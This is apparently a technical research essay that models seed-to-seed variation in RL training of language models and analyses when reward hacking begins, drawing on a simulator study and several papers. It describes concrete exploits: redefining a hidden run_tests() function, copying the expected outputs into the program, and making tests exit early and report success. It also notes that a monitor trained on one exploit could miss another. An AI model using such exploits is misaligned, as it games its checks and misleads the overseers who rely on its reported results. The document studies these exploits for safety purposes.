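The strength of self-reinforcement depends on how much the policy still has to learn. Suppose two correct solutions have probabilities in the ratio R, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many wrong answers. Under the average softmax update, R − 1/R then grows in proportion to the odds of earning a reward (derived here). If the two solutions start at 60:40 and the success rate rises from 50% to 91%, the odds grow tenfold and the split becomes about 89:11. At a success rate of 99%, it is about 99:1. Neither the learning rate nor the batch size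 appears in this relationship, so lower noise would not prevent the concentration.

If the two solutions start exactly level, R − 1/R is zero and the average update keeps them level. Noise has to give one of them a lead, which self-reinforcement then amplifies. Similarly, when the batch is finite, chance determines which of the Hawk-Dove players described earlier becomes aggressive.

### An experiment that could decide

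Neither equation exactly describes a language model's update, because the model's solutions share parameters and Adam rescales the gradient. Repeated training runs from the same checkpoint could show which equation is closer. The experimenter would choose problems with two equally rewarded solutions, measure how often the checkpoint produces each one, and count the runs in which each comes to dominate.

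The two accounts predict different winning rates. Let h again be the amount by which one sampled rollout raises the log-odds of the behaviour it used. If both behaviours are rare and about equally common, chance under self-reinforcement has the same effect as a random starting lead with a standard deviation of √h in the log of their ratio. The table gives the resulting probability that the more common behaviour wins, derived here for constant h.

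| Starting split | Neutral drift | Self-reinforcement, h = 0.02 | Self-reinforcement, h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52 : 48 | 52% | 71% | 60% |
| 60 : 40 | 60% | 99.8% | 90% |

If the starting split were 60:40, the more common behaviour would have only a 0.6% chance of winning ten times out of ten under neutral drift. An almost even starting split would be much less informative, particularly if h is large.

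Varying the batch size is another way to distinguish neutral drift from self-reinforcement. Under neutral drift, the time to fixation grows in proportion to the batch size. Under self-reinforcement from an even start, multiplying the batch size by four delays the collapse by a roughly constant number of steps, because the lead starts smaller but still grows exponentially. Another test takes less compute because it needs no long runs. The experimenter could draw many separate batches from one checkpoint, compute a single update from each, and average the changes in the two solutions' shares. The average should be zero under neutral drift, whereas the more common solution should gain under self-reinforcement.

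These tests may not isolate the effect of frequency even when the solutions earn equal reward, because the same gradient step may raise the probability of a short, formulaic solution more than that of a long one. The short solution would then gain on average even if both started with equal shares. Swapping which solution starts with the larger share would help separate this effect from self-reinforcement.

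Results from larger models also do not distinguish neutral drift from self-reinforcement. Lochab and colleagues modified GRPO to give rare correct solutions more weight, and trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts was on average 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher than with plain GRPO. Giving rare solutions more weight would counteract both effects, so the improvement is compatible with either.

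### A verifier that carries no information

A verifier can be noisy and still give useful feedback, provided that it accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Rad and colleagues measure this with

J = (true-positive rate) − (false-positive rate)

where the true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts 70% of both kinds has J = 0, and its verdict gives no information about correctness.

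In their theory, the average change in accuracy has the same sign as J. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on Python programming problems and adding artificial errors to the rewards. On problems held out from training, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. When J is zero, their theory predicts only drift, with no systematic improvement or decline.

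The policy still moves at J = 0, because some rollouts receive a reward and others don't, which gives them nonzero advantages. Suppose the two-behaviour policy starts at 50% correct, with a learning rate of 0.1 and normalised advantages (V = 1). After 1,000 steps with 16 rollouts each, random updates would give the log-odds a standard deviation of about 0.4, so accuracy would typically fall between 40% and 60%. With 256 rollouts per step, the range would be about 48% to 52% (derived here). Using more rollouts slows the drift, but it cannot add a signal that the verifier lacks.

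Averaging over runs hides this effect. If half the runs drift up and half drift down, the mean accuracy stays flat, as if the policy had stopped changing. Rad and colleagues plot the mean accuracy with a confidence band, which is the right way to find the sign of the average change. To detect drift, one would check whether the variance between runs grows with the number of steps and shrinks with the batch size.

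A verifier with J = 0 can also select strongly for an exploit. Suppose half of the incorrect answers are exploits, and the verifier accepts half of the correct answers, every exploit, and no other incorrect answers. The true-positive and false-positive rates are both 50%, so J is zero, but an exploit earns twice as much on average as a correct answer. Rad and colleagues assume that all incorrect answers have the same chance of acceptance, which is true when an experimenter flips rewards at random. An exploit breaks this assumption because it targets a particular weakness in the verifier.

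### Random rewards

Assigning rewards by coin toss removes this problem, because every kind of answer has the same expected reward. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that such rewards carry no information about correctness. Training never uses the verifier's output, so a different verifier would not change the distribution of training runs. Some models still improve under random rewards.

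Mao and colleagues studied two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an openly released 7-billion-parameter model. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of general pre-training, and the later one from shortly after the start of a second phase with more curated data. They used each checkpoint to generate rollouts for arithmetic problems and assigned the rollouts random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on the same stored rollouts and rewards for 500 updates, with 16 paired runs for each set of rollouts.

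| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Mean gain, in points | Mean gain without the best run (derived here) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 | 11.7 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the effect of a training signal depends on the starting model. The later checkpoint did gain more percentage points from both sets of rollouts, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, one exceptional run accounts for almost all of the later checkpoint's gain. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7, but these gains are nearly the same size in log-odds, at about 0.8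 and 0.9 (derived here from the mean accuracies). The same shift in log-odds changes accuracy more at 13.5% than at 2.5%, so much of the difference could reflect the checkpoints' starting accuracies.

In a separate experiment, they let the later checkpoint generate new rollouts during training. Its accuracy rose by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, but four runs finished between 59% and 77.5% while the other four changed little on average. Across twelve checkpoints from the second phase, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Because the 26.8-point gain is the highest of twelve averages, each from a few very different runs, it probably overstates the typical effect.

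### Why drift does not explain the average gains

Pure drift makes a behaviour more common in some runs and less common in others, but leaves its average frequency unchanged. The average over a few runs can rise by luck, but a real average gain must have another cause. Random rewards produce noise, and the large differences between runs are consistent with drift. Because these rewards favour no answer, the part of the change that is consistent across runs must come from the model, the prompts or the training algorithm.

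Random updates could account for some of the rise in mean accuracy because the relation between log-odds and probability is S-shaped. If they spread the log-odds symmetrically around a starting accuracy of 13.5%, with a standard deviation of 2, mean accuracy would rise to about 24%, although the median run would not improve (derived here). But symmetrical noise fits the eight runs poorly. Four runs rose to 59% or more, so about four should have fallen below 2%, losing nearly 12 points each. The other four lost at most 6 points on average.

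Mao and colleagues review several other proposed causes. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping in GRPO favours behaviour that is already likely under the model. For example, if a token has a probability of 90% and the clipping limit is 20% in either direction, the probability can rise by at most 11%, to 100%, so clipping never blocks an increase. But it does block further decreases once the probability has fallen to 72%. Random rewards could then make likely tokens more likely on average. This would raise accuracy if the model's most likely way of answering were better than its typical sample.

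Chen and colleagues dispute the clipping explanation, arguing that training does less harm to a more accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. Mao and colleagues object that their two checkpoints responded differently even to identical rollouts, but this objection is weaker if the responses were similar on the log-odds scale. Others attribute the gains to the model becoming more confident in its answers, or to test problems that were already in its training data. Mao and colleagues generated their arithmetic problems artificially, so leaked test problems cannot be the whole explanation.

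Mao and colleagues put more weight on what the model has already learned and the instructions in its prompt. They trained another checkpoint on prompts made of random tokens, with 32 runs in each of two conditions. In one, the prompt kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5%, and the best run finished at 68.5%. In the other, the whole prompt was random, and accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every evaluation. The rewards were random in both conditions, so the instruction must have made the difference.

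However, the best result among 32 runs depends on the spread of the results as well as their direction. An instruction that prompts the model to write mathematical reasoning may direct the gradient noise towards mathematical behaviour, which would produce larger rises and falls. The average and median changes in each condition are better evidence of a consistent push than the best run.

### Two exploits with the same reward

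Suppose a programming task has two exploits. One copies the expected outputs into the program, and the other makes the test stop early and report success. Both always earn full reward, and honest attempts often fail. Selection favours both exploits over honest attempts, so some form of reward hacking may take over in every run, but the reward doesn't determine which exploit the policy ends up using.

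If the two exploits start at nearly equal probabilities, the winner may differ between seeds under either neutral drift or self-reinforcement. If one starts well ahead, self-reinforcement would make it win almost every run, unless h is large enough for a few early samples to reverse its lead. Under neutral drift, the less common exploit would still win some runs, in proportion to its starting share. Five runs that all end in the same exploit are therefore weak evidence that the other is harmless. If a sixth run ends in the other exploit, a monitor trained to recognise only the first could miss the reward hacking.

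## How much should the start of reward hacking vary between seeds?

Even if every replicate ends up using the same exploit, some will start hacking earlier than others. The drift model predicts how much the onset times should vary and how that variation depends on the learning rate η and the batch size B.

### Three parts of the onset time

Reward hacking can't start until the policy samples the exploit. If each rollout contains the exploit with probability p0, a batch of B rollouts contains at least one with probability q = 1 − (1 − p0)^B. The wait then follows a geometric distribution, with a mean of 1/q steps and a standard deviation of √(1 − q)/q. If exploits are much rarer than one per batch, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the mean. At p0 = 0.0001 and B = 256, the wait averages 40 steps with a standard deviation of 39. Increasing the batch to 1,024 cuts the average to about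 10 steps, but the policy still needs about the same number of rollouts. At p0 = 0.05, almost every batch contains an exploit, so there is essentially no wait.

After the exploit is first sampled, it is still rare for a while, and chance can raise or lower its probability. Once it is common enough, its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly the same in every run. Luck in the early phase mostly makes that curve earlier or later.

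Biologists divide the spread of a favourable mutation in a similar way. In *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, Desai and Fisher combine the chance effects of the early phase into a single random delay, after which the mutation spreads deterministically. In their model a mutation first has to create the variant, whereas an exploit already has some probability under the policy, and developers can estimate that probability before training.

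### Exploits that start above the threshold frequency

Suppose p0 is well above the threshold frequency p*, below which drift outweighs selection. Under the direct update on probabilities, selection raises the exploit's log-odds by ηΔ per step, so

mean onset at 50% ≈ log((1 − p0)/p0) / (ηΔ)

Noise adds a variance of η²V/(Bp(1 − p)) to the log-odds at each step. A run whose log-odds are ahead by x reaches the onset threshold x/(ηΔ) steps early, so dividing the noise variance by (ηΔ)² gives its contribution to the variance of the onset time. Adding these contributions along the average path gives (derived here)

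variance of onset ≈ V/(ηBΔ³) × [1/p0 − 1/(1 − p0) + 2 log((1 − p0)/p0)]

For a rare exploit, 1/p0 is the largest term in the bracket, and the standard deviation is roughly √(V/(ηBΔ³p0)).

With η = 0.1, Δ = 0.1, V = 1 and p0 = 0.05, the mean onset is 294 steps. The short formula gives a standard deviation of 28 steps at B = 256 and 14 at B = 1,024, while the full bracket gives 31 and 16. With η = 0.2 and B = 256, the mean is 147 steps and the two formulas give standard deviations of 20 and 22. The table uses the full bracket.

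| Change from η = 0.1, B = 256 | Mean, steps | Standard deviation, steps | Mean, rollouts | Standard deviation, rollouts | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 294 | 31 | 75,400 | 8,000 | 10.6% |
| Double η | 147 | 22 | 37,700 | 5,600 | 15.0% |
| Double B | 294 | 22 | 150,800 | 11,300 | 7.5% |
| Double both | 147 | 16 | 75,400 | 8,000 | 10.6% |
| Four times B | 294 | 16 | 301,500 | 15,900 | 5.3% |

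Doubling the learning rate reduces the standard deviation, across seeds, of the step at which reward hacking starts. It reduces the mean by a larger factor, so the relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rises. The relative spread is proportional to √(η/B), so doubling both the learning rate η and the batch size B leaves it unchanged. If the start is measured in rollouts instead of steps, its distribution also stays the same.

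Most of the variation between seeds arises early. In the example, the rise from 5% to 10% takes a quarter of the time but contributes nearly half the variance.

The ordinary softmax update is slower and gives a narrower relative spread. With the same settings and B = 256, the mean onset is about 2,480 steps with a standard deviation of about 103, or 4% (derived here). For a rare exploit, the relative spread is about √(ηV/(2BΔ)) regardless of p0, because selection and noise in the log-odds weaken together as p0 falls. Interference noise from unrelated rollouts adds a relative spread of about √(ηκ/(3BΔp0)), which grows as the exploit becomes rarer. This added spread is 11% with κ = 0.1, B = 256 and p0 = 0.01.

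All of these expressions are proportional to √(η/B), so the prediction is the same whichever update rule a network resembles more closely, but it does depend on the optimiser. Under Adam, when noise dominates the gradient, η√B replaces η. Quadrupling the batch at the same nominal learning rate should then halve the mean onset in steps and reduce the relative spread by about 30%. Under plain gradient descent, the same change leaves the mean unchanged and halves the relative spread.

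### Exploits that start below it

Below p*, the formula for the standard deviation fails because many runs lose the exploit and the runs that keep it are not typical. With p0 = 0.001 and B = 256, the formula gives 199 steps, but the standard deviation among runs in which the exploit takes over is about 127 steps.

*Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (Boenkost, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) analyses the biological version of this effect. Under moderately strong selection, a mutation with selective advantage s that starts as a single copy in a population of N, and survives, takes about log(Ns)/s generations to become common, rather than the log(N)/s one might expect. The mutations that survive are mostly the ones that grew unusually fast at first, so they behave almost as if they had started with 1/s copies.

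Under the direct update, an exploit that survives from far below p* behaves as if it had started at about p*/2, plus a random delay. The delay has a standard deviation of 1.28/(ηΔ) steps, which doesn't depend on the batch size. This agrees with Desai and Fisher's width of about 1/s for the distribution of fixation times. The next table, derived here, applies the calculation to p0 = 0.001 with the other settings as before. The chance of takeover includes the earlier correction for large steps.

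| Batch size | Threshold frequency p* | Runs in which the exploit takes over | Mean onset in those runs | Standard deviation in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.6% | 22% | 540 | 127 |
| 256 | 0.4% | 47% | 650 | 127 |
| 1,024 | 0.1% | 89% | 720 | 116 |
| 4,096 | 0.02% | over 99.9% | 700 | 55 |

The standard deviation hardly changes until p* falls well below p0, so the √(η/B) rule applies only above the threshold frequency. Among the runs that hack, hacking also starts later on average as the batch size increases to about 1,024, because small batches eliminate the exploit unless it starts fast. Larger batches let hacking take over more often, but comparing only the runs that hacked would suggest that they delay it.

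Onset times in this regime have a long right tail. For a very rare exploit, among runs that eventually hack, 5% start at least 146 steps before the median and 5% start at least 260 steps after it. With a budget of 700 steps at B = 256, about a third of all runs would start hacking. Another 13% would start later if training continued, and the exploit would be gone in the remaining 53%.

The ordinary softmax update also gives onset times a right tail, but the exploit is never lost completely. Selection is proportional to p, so a rare exploit takes about 2.7 times as long to take over if interference lowers its log-odds by 1, and about 37% as long if interference raises them by 1. Bad luck therefore delays onset more than the same amount of good luck speeds it up, and an unlucky run may end with the exploit still rare.

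### The choice of onset threshold

An onset threshold of 2% gives more relative spread than one of 50%, because most of the chance variation arises while the exploit is rare. Suppose p0 is 0.01 and B is 1,024 under the direct update. The exploit reaches 2% after about 70 steps, with a standard deviation of 22, and 50% after about 460 steps, with a standard deviation of 33 (derived here). The relative spread falls from 32% to 7% because the later growth adds nearly 400 steps to the mean but relatively little scatter. Relative spreads from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both used the same starting probability and threshold.

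A low threshold also makes sampling noise more likely to cause false onsets. If the true probability of hacking stays at 1%, a batch of 256 rollouts has a 4.5% chance of containing 2% or more hacking rollouts. About half of such runs would pass a 2% threshold within 15 steps even though the policy had not changed. Sampling noise matters less for a threshold near 50%. In the example with a mean of 294 steps, the sampled share typically reaches one half about 15 steps before p does, and the extra scatter of about 7 steps adds little to the existing scatter of 31 steps.

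*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates when reward hacking starts using 12 pairs of thresholds chosen in advance. It smooths two signals over time: how far the flawed reward exceeds a clean one, and how common the shortcut is. For each pair, it finds the first step at which both signals pass their thresholds, and it takes the most frequent step as the onset. Smoothing prevents many false onsets but can delay real ones. The most frequent step still depends on which pairs are on the list, and it may come from different pairs for different seeds, which would add to the measured spread.

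### Runs that never reach the threshold

Leaving out runs that end before they start hacking makes the average onset too early. Deng and colleagues instead record the last training step as the onset for those runs, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because hacking would have started later, if at all.

The error in the spread can be larger than the error in the mean. In the example with η = 0.1 and B = 256, about 43% of runs would not have reached the threshold if every run stopped at step 300. Whether the experimenter drops these runs or records them as 300, the standard deviation is about 20 steps instead of 31 (derived here, assuming normally distributed onsets). At η = 0.2 nearly every run would finish, with a standard deviation of 22, so the lower learning rate would appear to have less scatter in steps, the reverse of the prediction. If the unfinished runs were recorded as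 300, doubling the learning rate would also seem to double the relative spread, when the model predicts an increase of 41%.

Runs that end before hacking starts can also affect the measured accuracy of a simulator that predicts onset. In Deng and colleagues' main comparison, their simulator and the estimate from five real runs both have exactly zero error for the recipe with the lowest learning rate. This is probably because no run hacked, so every onset was recorded as the last step. The simulator's average error over all eight recipes is 11.3%, and leaving this one out raises it to 12.9% (derived here). Predicting that a recipe won't lead to hacking within the budget is useful, but it differs from predicting when hacking starts.

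A better summary is the share of runs that have begun to hack by each step. A run that hasn't hacked by the end of its training budget then counts only as evidence that any hacking would start later. The median onset also works if more than half of the runs start hacking within the budget. The mean onset over all runs is undefined if some would never hack.

### Other reasons for replicates to differ

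A seed often determines both the prompt order and the rollout sampling. If prompts that allow the exploit come early, hacking may begin early too. Larger batches contain more prompts and average out some of this variation, so prompt order can make the variation depend on batch size, much as drift from rollout sampling does. An experimenter can separate the two effects by fixing the prompt order while varying the other random choices. Deng and colleagues did this by specifying the prompt order as part of each recipe.

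Initial weights matter less than in ordinary training, because replicates usually start from the same checkpoint. Deng and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. These matrices usually start with partly random values, which could change how strongly one rollout affects another. If the replicates start from different checkpoints, p0 can also vary. Under the direct update, a standard deviation of δ in the starting log-odds contributes a standard deviation of δ/(ηΔ) steps to the onset. Its contribution to the relative spread is δ/log((1 − p0)/p0), which changing η or B cannot reduce.

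Two runs with the same seed can also diverge because computers round the results of arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give slightly different totals. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes varying batch sizes on the server that generates text as the largest source of such differences. A batch here is the group of requests that the server processes together, so the same prompt can produce different outputs depending on what else is running.

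Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured how much a behaviour that the reward ignored varied between training runs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles and recorded how often it admitted failure when it had not solved a puzzle. Across 20 seeds, which changed both the prompt order and the sampling, the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%. They then kept the seed fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch for computation, which left the updates mathematically identical. Across six such configurations, the share of failures admitted still ranged from 19% to 85%. Five repeats of one configuration all gave exactly the same result.

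Rounding errors are probably too small to push a behaviour that far directly. More likely, they change a few sampled tokens, after which the two runs draw different rollouts and accumulate different gradient noise. In that case, hardware differences act like a new seed, and their effect should follow the same √(η/B) rule instead of adding a separate amount of spread.

Results from pretraining are compatible with this. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. However, each measured value comes from five models, so it is uncertain by about a third.

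Numerical differences can also change the mean. Many training systems generate rollouts with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) warns that this mismatch can destabilise training. If the mismatch consistently favours some outputs, it acts as a change in selection, and a larger batch will not average it out.

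### Results that would count against the model

For an exploit well above p*, the clearest evidence against the model would be a relative spread that stays the same when η/B changes. This would suggest that the replicates differ in their starting points or in something else that batch size doesn't affect. Under plain gradient descent, it would also contradict the model if the relative spread changed substantially when the learning rate and batch size both doubled. Under Adam, the corresponding test is to double the learning rate and quadruple the batch size.

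Another test uses a design from Feng and colleagues, who saved the complete training state halfway through a run and continued it ten times, changing only the random choices in later rollouts. In the most variable of eight such tests, the final share of failures the model admitted ranged from 11% to 88%. The median standard deviation across the eight was 10 percentage points, compared with 19 for full retraining, so much of the variation in that behaviour can arise in the second half of training. But the reward doesn't select for admitting failure, so the drift model gives no reason to expect most of its variation to arise early.

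When an exploit has a positive reward gap, branches that start late should vary much less than complete runs. In the example with p0 = 0.01 and B = 1,024, complete runs have a standard deviation of 33 steps, while branches that start when the exploit has reached 20% should have a standard deviation of about 8 steps (derived here). If the branches varied as much as complete runs, early drift could not be the main cause of the spread.

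Such comparisons need more seeds than developers usually run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that detecting a five-point gain in a score requires 16 seeds per setting when the standard deviation between seeds is also five points. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation in mean onset would likewise require 16 seeds per setting. The paper also warns against estimating the standard deviation from checkpoints of a single run, because variation between checkpoints doesn't measure how much seeds differ.

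Comparing spreads is harder than comparing means. With ten seeds at each batch size, a standard test would detect a halving of the standard deviation in about 63% of experiments, and with twenty seeds in about 90%. When only the learning rate doubles, the model predicts that the relative spread changes by a factor of √2, which the test would detect in about a quarter of experiments with ten seeds per setting. These figures are derived here, assuming roughly normal onset times and a one-sided test at the 5% level. With ten seeds, therefore, failing to find a difference after doubling the learning rate would be weak evidence against drift.

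## What do repeated runs show about when reward hacking begins?

Measuring how much the start of reward hacking varies takes many runs with identical settings, and few experimenters pay for them. Deng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times under each of eight recipes, averaging about 49 GPU-hours per run. Other groups have repeated their runs fewer times, which adds some evidence, mostly about how runs end.

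### 325 runs with a known loophole

The eight recipes come from a collection of 325 GRPO runs that used 33 recipes and produced more than 19 million rollouts. A recipe specifies the starting model, the prompts and their order, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. The models are Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and the tasks are medium and hard LeetCode programming problems.

In 305 of the runs, the loophole involved run_tests(), a function that the prompt mentions as evaluating the solution but doesn't show. If the model writes its own function with that name, the grader also accepts a pass from the model's version. Passing either check earns 3 points, and code that compiles earns another 0.5, so a successful hack earns as much as a correct solution. In the other 20 runs, the loophole was the one described at the start, where a program can copy the worked examples.

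Deng and colleagues count a rollout as a hack if it passes its own tests but fails the real ones, or if its tests are rigged, even when the solution is correct. A correct solution earns no more with a rigged test than without one, so the reward doesn't favour rigging tests on problems the model solves correctly. Those rollouts still count towards the hacking share, and so towards the onset threshold of one half.

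The default peak learning rate was 0.00007. Runs of the larger model averaged about 193 steps, or roughly three passes through the 992 problems in the set.

### A simulator with one source of chance

SimHack, the simulator that gives the paper its name, predicts onset without training the target model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of three behaviours: a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It estimates the starting values from 1,024 rollouts per problem. Each simulated step then works as follows:

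- For every prompt in the batch, the simulator draws the numbers of correct, hacking and other rollouts from a multinomial distribution, the extension of the binomial to more than two outcomes.
- It gives the rollouts their rewards and normalises them within each prompt, as GRPO does.
- Fitted coefficients convert the result into a change g in the log-odds of correct solutions and hacks (relative to other behaviour) on every problem, including those outside the batch.
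- A running average of g, multiplied by a factor that follows the learning-rate schedule, is added to the log-odds.

The change has the form g = A·x + b, where x is the total shift in log-odds since training began, and A and b depend on the sampled batch. Because of b, a hack on one problem can make hacks on another more likely. Correct solutions can also raise or lower the log-odds of hacking elsewhere, so the simulator includes interference noise.

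Once the coefficients are fitted, the multinomial draw is the only random part of the simulation. Simulated runs of one recipe share the same prompt order and starting probabilities, so they differ only through drift. Deng and colleagues fitted the coefficients to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then simulated each of the eight recipes for the larger model 100 times. The simulated median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between simulated and real medians was 0.85.

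This success is compatible with sampling noise having a large effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. A simulator that replaced each random draw with its expected value might predict the medians just as well. Deng and colleagues don't report this comparison, and their two main scores test the middle of the distribution, not its spread.

Another score compares the 20th percentile of simulated onsets with that of real onsets, and penalises a late prediction four times as heavily as an early one. For three recipes this score is about 0.15, most likely because the early simulated runs began hacking too late. This would happen if the simulated runs varied too little, or if they were all late by a similar amount. The median errors for these recipes, 14% to 19%, are large enough that a general delay alone could explain the score.

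The starting probabilities are also least certain for rare exploits, where drift matters most. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear about once on average in 1,024 rollouts, and on many problems it would not appear at all. For those problems, the simulator starts from a small positive value chosen in advance.

### Five runs compared with five others

Deng and colleagues also tested how well real runs predict other real runs. They split the ten runs of each recipe into two groups of five, used the median of one group to predict the median of the other, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The average error was 24%. The correlation between the two groups' rankings of the eight recipes was only 0.67, so five runs per recipe are too few to rank similar recipes reliably.

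If onsets are normally distributed, the medians of two sets of five runs differ on average by about 0.6 standard deviations, so dividing each recipe's error by 0.6 gives a rough estimate of its relative spread (derived here). All recipes in the table except the first used a learning rate of 0.00007. The shuffle number identifies the fixed random order of the prompts.

| Prompt order | Rollouts per prompt | Error of five-run median | Estimated relative spread | Simulator's error |
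|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle 42, learning rate 0.00003 | 16 | 0% | None measurable | 0% |
| Shuffle 1 | 16 | 17% | 28% | 13% |
| Shuffle 2 | 16 | 28% | 46% | 14% |
| Most often hacked first | 16 | 27% | 45% | 8% |
| Least often hacked first | 16 | 45% | 74% | 18% |
| Easiest first | 16 | 9% | 15% | 10% |
| Shuffle 42 | 32 | 40% | 67% | 19% |
| Shuffle 42 | 64 | 22% | 37% | 8% |

Excluding the first recipe, the estimates average about 45%. The true average is probably nearer 40%, because the error is divided by a median that is sometimes low by chance, which inflates the largest values.

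Each row's estimate is much less certain than the average, with an uncertainty of about half its value (derived here). When ten runs are split in half, the distance between the two medians depends heavily on the gap between the fifth and sixth onsets, which varies by chance. The fivefold difference between the easiest-first order and the least-often-hacked-first order is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, particularly since these are the lowest and highest of seven estimates.

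The same calculation explains how the simulator can predict real runs better than other real runs do. In any split of ten runs, one group's median is at or before the fifth onset, and the other's is at or after the sixth. A prediction between those two onsets misses the two medians by an average of half the distance between the medians. Even a perfect prediction of the ten-run median would have had an error of about 12% in this test (derived here), so the simulator's 11.3% is about as low an error as the test allows.

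### Is the spread as large as sampling predicts?

Other researchers had trained the same model on the same loophole with the same learning rate and batch size, and their results make a rough check possible. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of rollouts. Hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps in each of three runs. (This threshold is lower than one half, because the model solved only a minority of the problems.)

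In the ordinary softmax model, if each sampled exploit raises a rare exploit's log-odds by h, reward hacking begins after about 1/(B·p0·h) steps on average, with a relative spread across runs of about √(h/2). If the policy samples 0.23 exploits per step at the start (B·p0) and onset is near step 90, h is about 0.05 and the relative spread is about 15% (derived here).

In three runs, reward hacking began after 80 to 100 steps, which suggests a relative spread of about 13%. This is close to the 15% expected from sampling of independent exploits alone. The two most similar recipes in the larger data set, shuffles 1 and 2, have spreads of 28% and 46%. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out 15%, but together they suggest that this sampling explains only part of the variation.

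Drift could still account for the rest of the spread. The calculation assumes that exploits arrive one at a time and that other rollouts have no effect. If hacks are concentrated on a few problems, they arrive in clusters, and each cluster acts like one larger step. Clusters would need to contain about six exploits to raise the relative spread from 15% to 37%. Interference noise would also add to the spread. So would the random starting values of the added LoRA matrices, but these aren't part of drift. Comparing the spread of simulated and real onsets would help separate these explanations, because the simulator includes clusters and interference but no random starting weights.

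### What a lower learning rate did

At a learning rate of 0.00003, the error was zero for both the median and the 20th percentile. If even one run had reached the threshold early, some of the splits would have disagreed, so this result supports the earlier inference that no run reached it before training ended.

The selection part of the model predicts this. The learning rate rises for ten steps and then falls along a cosine curve. If it falls to zero at step 200, the learning rates over a whole run at 0.00003 add up to the same total as those over the first 50 steps of a run at 0.00007 (derived here). An exploit that takes 80 to 100 steps to become common at the higher rate would still be far from common at the end of the run at the lower rate.

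The result can therefore be explained without any special effect of noise. It also can't be used to test the predicted change in relative spread, because runs that never reach the threshold have no measured onset. The two recipes that share this recipe's prompt order differ from it in both learning rate and number of rollouts, so even a difference in mean onset could be due to either.

### Why did more rollouts bring hacking forward?

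Deng and colleagues found that raising the number of rollouts per prompt can make hacking begin earlier. They suggest that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack, which training can then reinforce. This effect exists but looks too small to matter much here. At a starting frequency of 0.09%, the first hack takes about five steps to appear on average with 256 rollouts and just under two with 1,024. Finding the hack three steps sooner makes little difference if onset comes near step 90. The wait could be longer if the hack tends to appear on only a few problems, but then it would depend mostly on when those problems come up.

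Stronger selection under GRPO could have a much larger effect. A lone success in a group of G rollouts gets an advantage of √(G − 1), so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt, with the same number of prompts, roughly doubles selection per step under plain gradient descent. It could quadruple selection under Adam, which takes larger steps when gradients are less noisy. The increase is smaller on problems that the model often solves.

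Weaker drift alone wouldn't make hacking begin earlier. According to the earlier calculations, it hardly changes the mean onset of a fairly common exploit, and for a rarer one it can delay the mean onset among the runs that hack.

The simulator provides weak evidence about the cause. It averages over the rollouts for each prompt and normalises rewards within the group, so it includes the effects of the larger sample and the larger GRPO advantage. It omits Adam's response to lower noise, because its steps don't get larger as the batch grows. Deng and colleagues fitted it only to runs with 16 rollouts per prompt. It predicted the median onset to within 8% with 64 rollouts, but its error with 32 rollouts was 19%.

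In the table, only the recipes with 32 and 64 rollouts share both a prompt order and a learning rate. From 32 to 64 rollouts, the error of the five-run median fell from 40% to 22%, an estimated fall of 45%. The model's predictions range from no change in relative spread (under Adam, if successes are rare) to a 29% fall (under plain gradient descent, if the advantage stays constant). With ten runs per recipe, the estimate is compatible with that whole range.

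No matched recipe uses 16 rollouts. Across the unmatched recipes, the errors do not fall steadily from 16 to 64 rollouts, and the error with 32 is larger than in most recipes with 16. Chance or differences in prompt order could hide a trend.

### Prompt order and starting frequency

Prompt order had a large effect on when hacking began. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orders designed to delay hacking, then trained the model with them. On average, hacking began after nearly twice as many steps (96.6% more) as with four simpler orders. The learning rate and batch size didn't explain the delay, so it must have come from what the model trained on and when.

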